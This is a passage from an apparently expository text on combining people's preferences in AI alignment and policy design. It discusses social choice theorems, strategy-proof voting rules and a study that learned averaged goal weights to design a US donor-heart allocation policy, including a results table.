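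The claim is convincing for tone and length, which affect only the person reading. The paper excludes behaviour that affects others, arguing that factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to third parties should be the same for everyone, and that political and other sensitive topics need safeguards. Somebody has to set these limits for all users, and the paper recommends open deliberation and rules that people can contest. It also cites Arrow's theorem against pooling preferences, but concedes that the theorem does not apply directly to reward models, which fit scores to choices instead of combining complete rankings.

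Personalisation cannot help the village either, because the charity can pay for only one project. For shared decisions, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning each person's utilities separately and then combining them by a rule that designers choose openly. For example, designers could maximise a weighted sum while limiting how much any person may lose across all the decisions a system makes. If the villagers' choice came up every year, always giving cash would leave Cara with nothing. Alternating between cash and the clinic would give Ana, Ben and Cara averages of 9.5, 5 and 4, while lowering the total only from 19 to 18.5.

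Wojtowicz and colleagues also look for rules that give nobody a reason to lie. One is to pick a participant at random and do what that person wants. Another is to hold a separate vote on each decision. Both protect against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so they discard the information that would have let the charity avoid Arrow's theorem.

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify the weighted sum. But his theorem concerns utilities based on preferences between gambles, and they take people's utilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also appeals to axioms to defend adding up utilities, and acknowledges that its utilities describe outcomes that are sure to happen, not gambles. Designers who add such utilities therefore need a separate argument that the numbers measure what matters.

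### Allocating donor hearts

A donated heart can go to only one patient, so a transplant system needs a single policy even when people disagree about its aims. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) learned how 26 people weighed six goals for the American system, averaged their weights, and designed a policy to match the average.

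Zilberstein and colleagues asked respondents to compare results for the whole country instead of asking which of two patients should get a heart. They argue that questions about individual patients mix up what people want the system to achieve with how they think it should do so. Respondents chose between two options or said that it was too close to call. In one comparison, the second option gave recipients an average of 10.4 extra years of life instead of 9.7, and meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. It also meant 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged areas. But someone who believes the sickest patient has a right to the next heart, whatever this does to the averages, can't express that view in these comparisons.

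An algorithm chose each comparison to narrow down the respondent's weights, and this took about 40 questions on average. The weights predicted 76 percent of each person's answers to ten further questions. The method treats each person's utility as a weighted sum of the six goals, so averaging the weights has the same effect as adding up everyone's utilities, once the weights are on a common scale.

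Zilberstein and colleagues tested their policy in a simulation based on American records from April to December 2019. The table compares their policy with the current one and with one that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life. The scores in the last row use the averaged weights, and a planner who knew about every heart and patient in advance would score 1.

| Goal | Average weight (standard deviation) | Current policy | Most life years | New policy |
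|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
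| Miles travelled per heart (fewer is better) | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The new policy does better than the current one on every goal except distance, to which respondents gave little weight. But the policy based only on years of life already scores 0.92, so most of the improvement does not depend on knowing the exact weights. Learning them mattered mainly for the two disadvantaged groups, who get more transplants under the new policy than under the one based only on years of life. Zilberstein and colleagues also used the same averaged weights to design the policy and to judge it, so the scores cannot show whether those weights are right.

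The averages conceal a good deal of disagreement, especially about patients who are hard to match, where the standard deviation is larger than the average weight. Suppose a change would improve waiting-list survival by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reduce transplants for people from disadvantaged areas by 0.3 on the same kind of scale. By the average weights, it would be an improvement:

0.28 × 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.029

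A respondent who gave these goals weights of 0.1 and 0.2 would score the same change at −0.04 and oppose it.

Averaging also gives respondents a reason to exaggerate. A respondent whose true weight for waiting-list survival was 0.28 could answer as if nothing else mattered and raise the average from 0.28 to about 0.31. Zilberstein and colleagues note that designers could replace the average with a rule that resists such tactics or gives more weight to fairness. They recruited their respondents from academic communities, and patients waiting for a heart might weigh the six goals differently.
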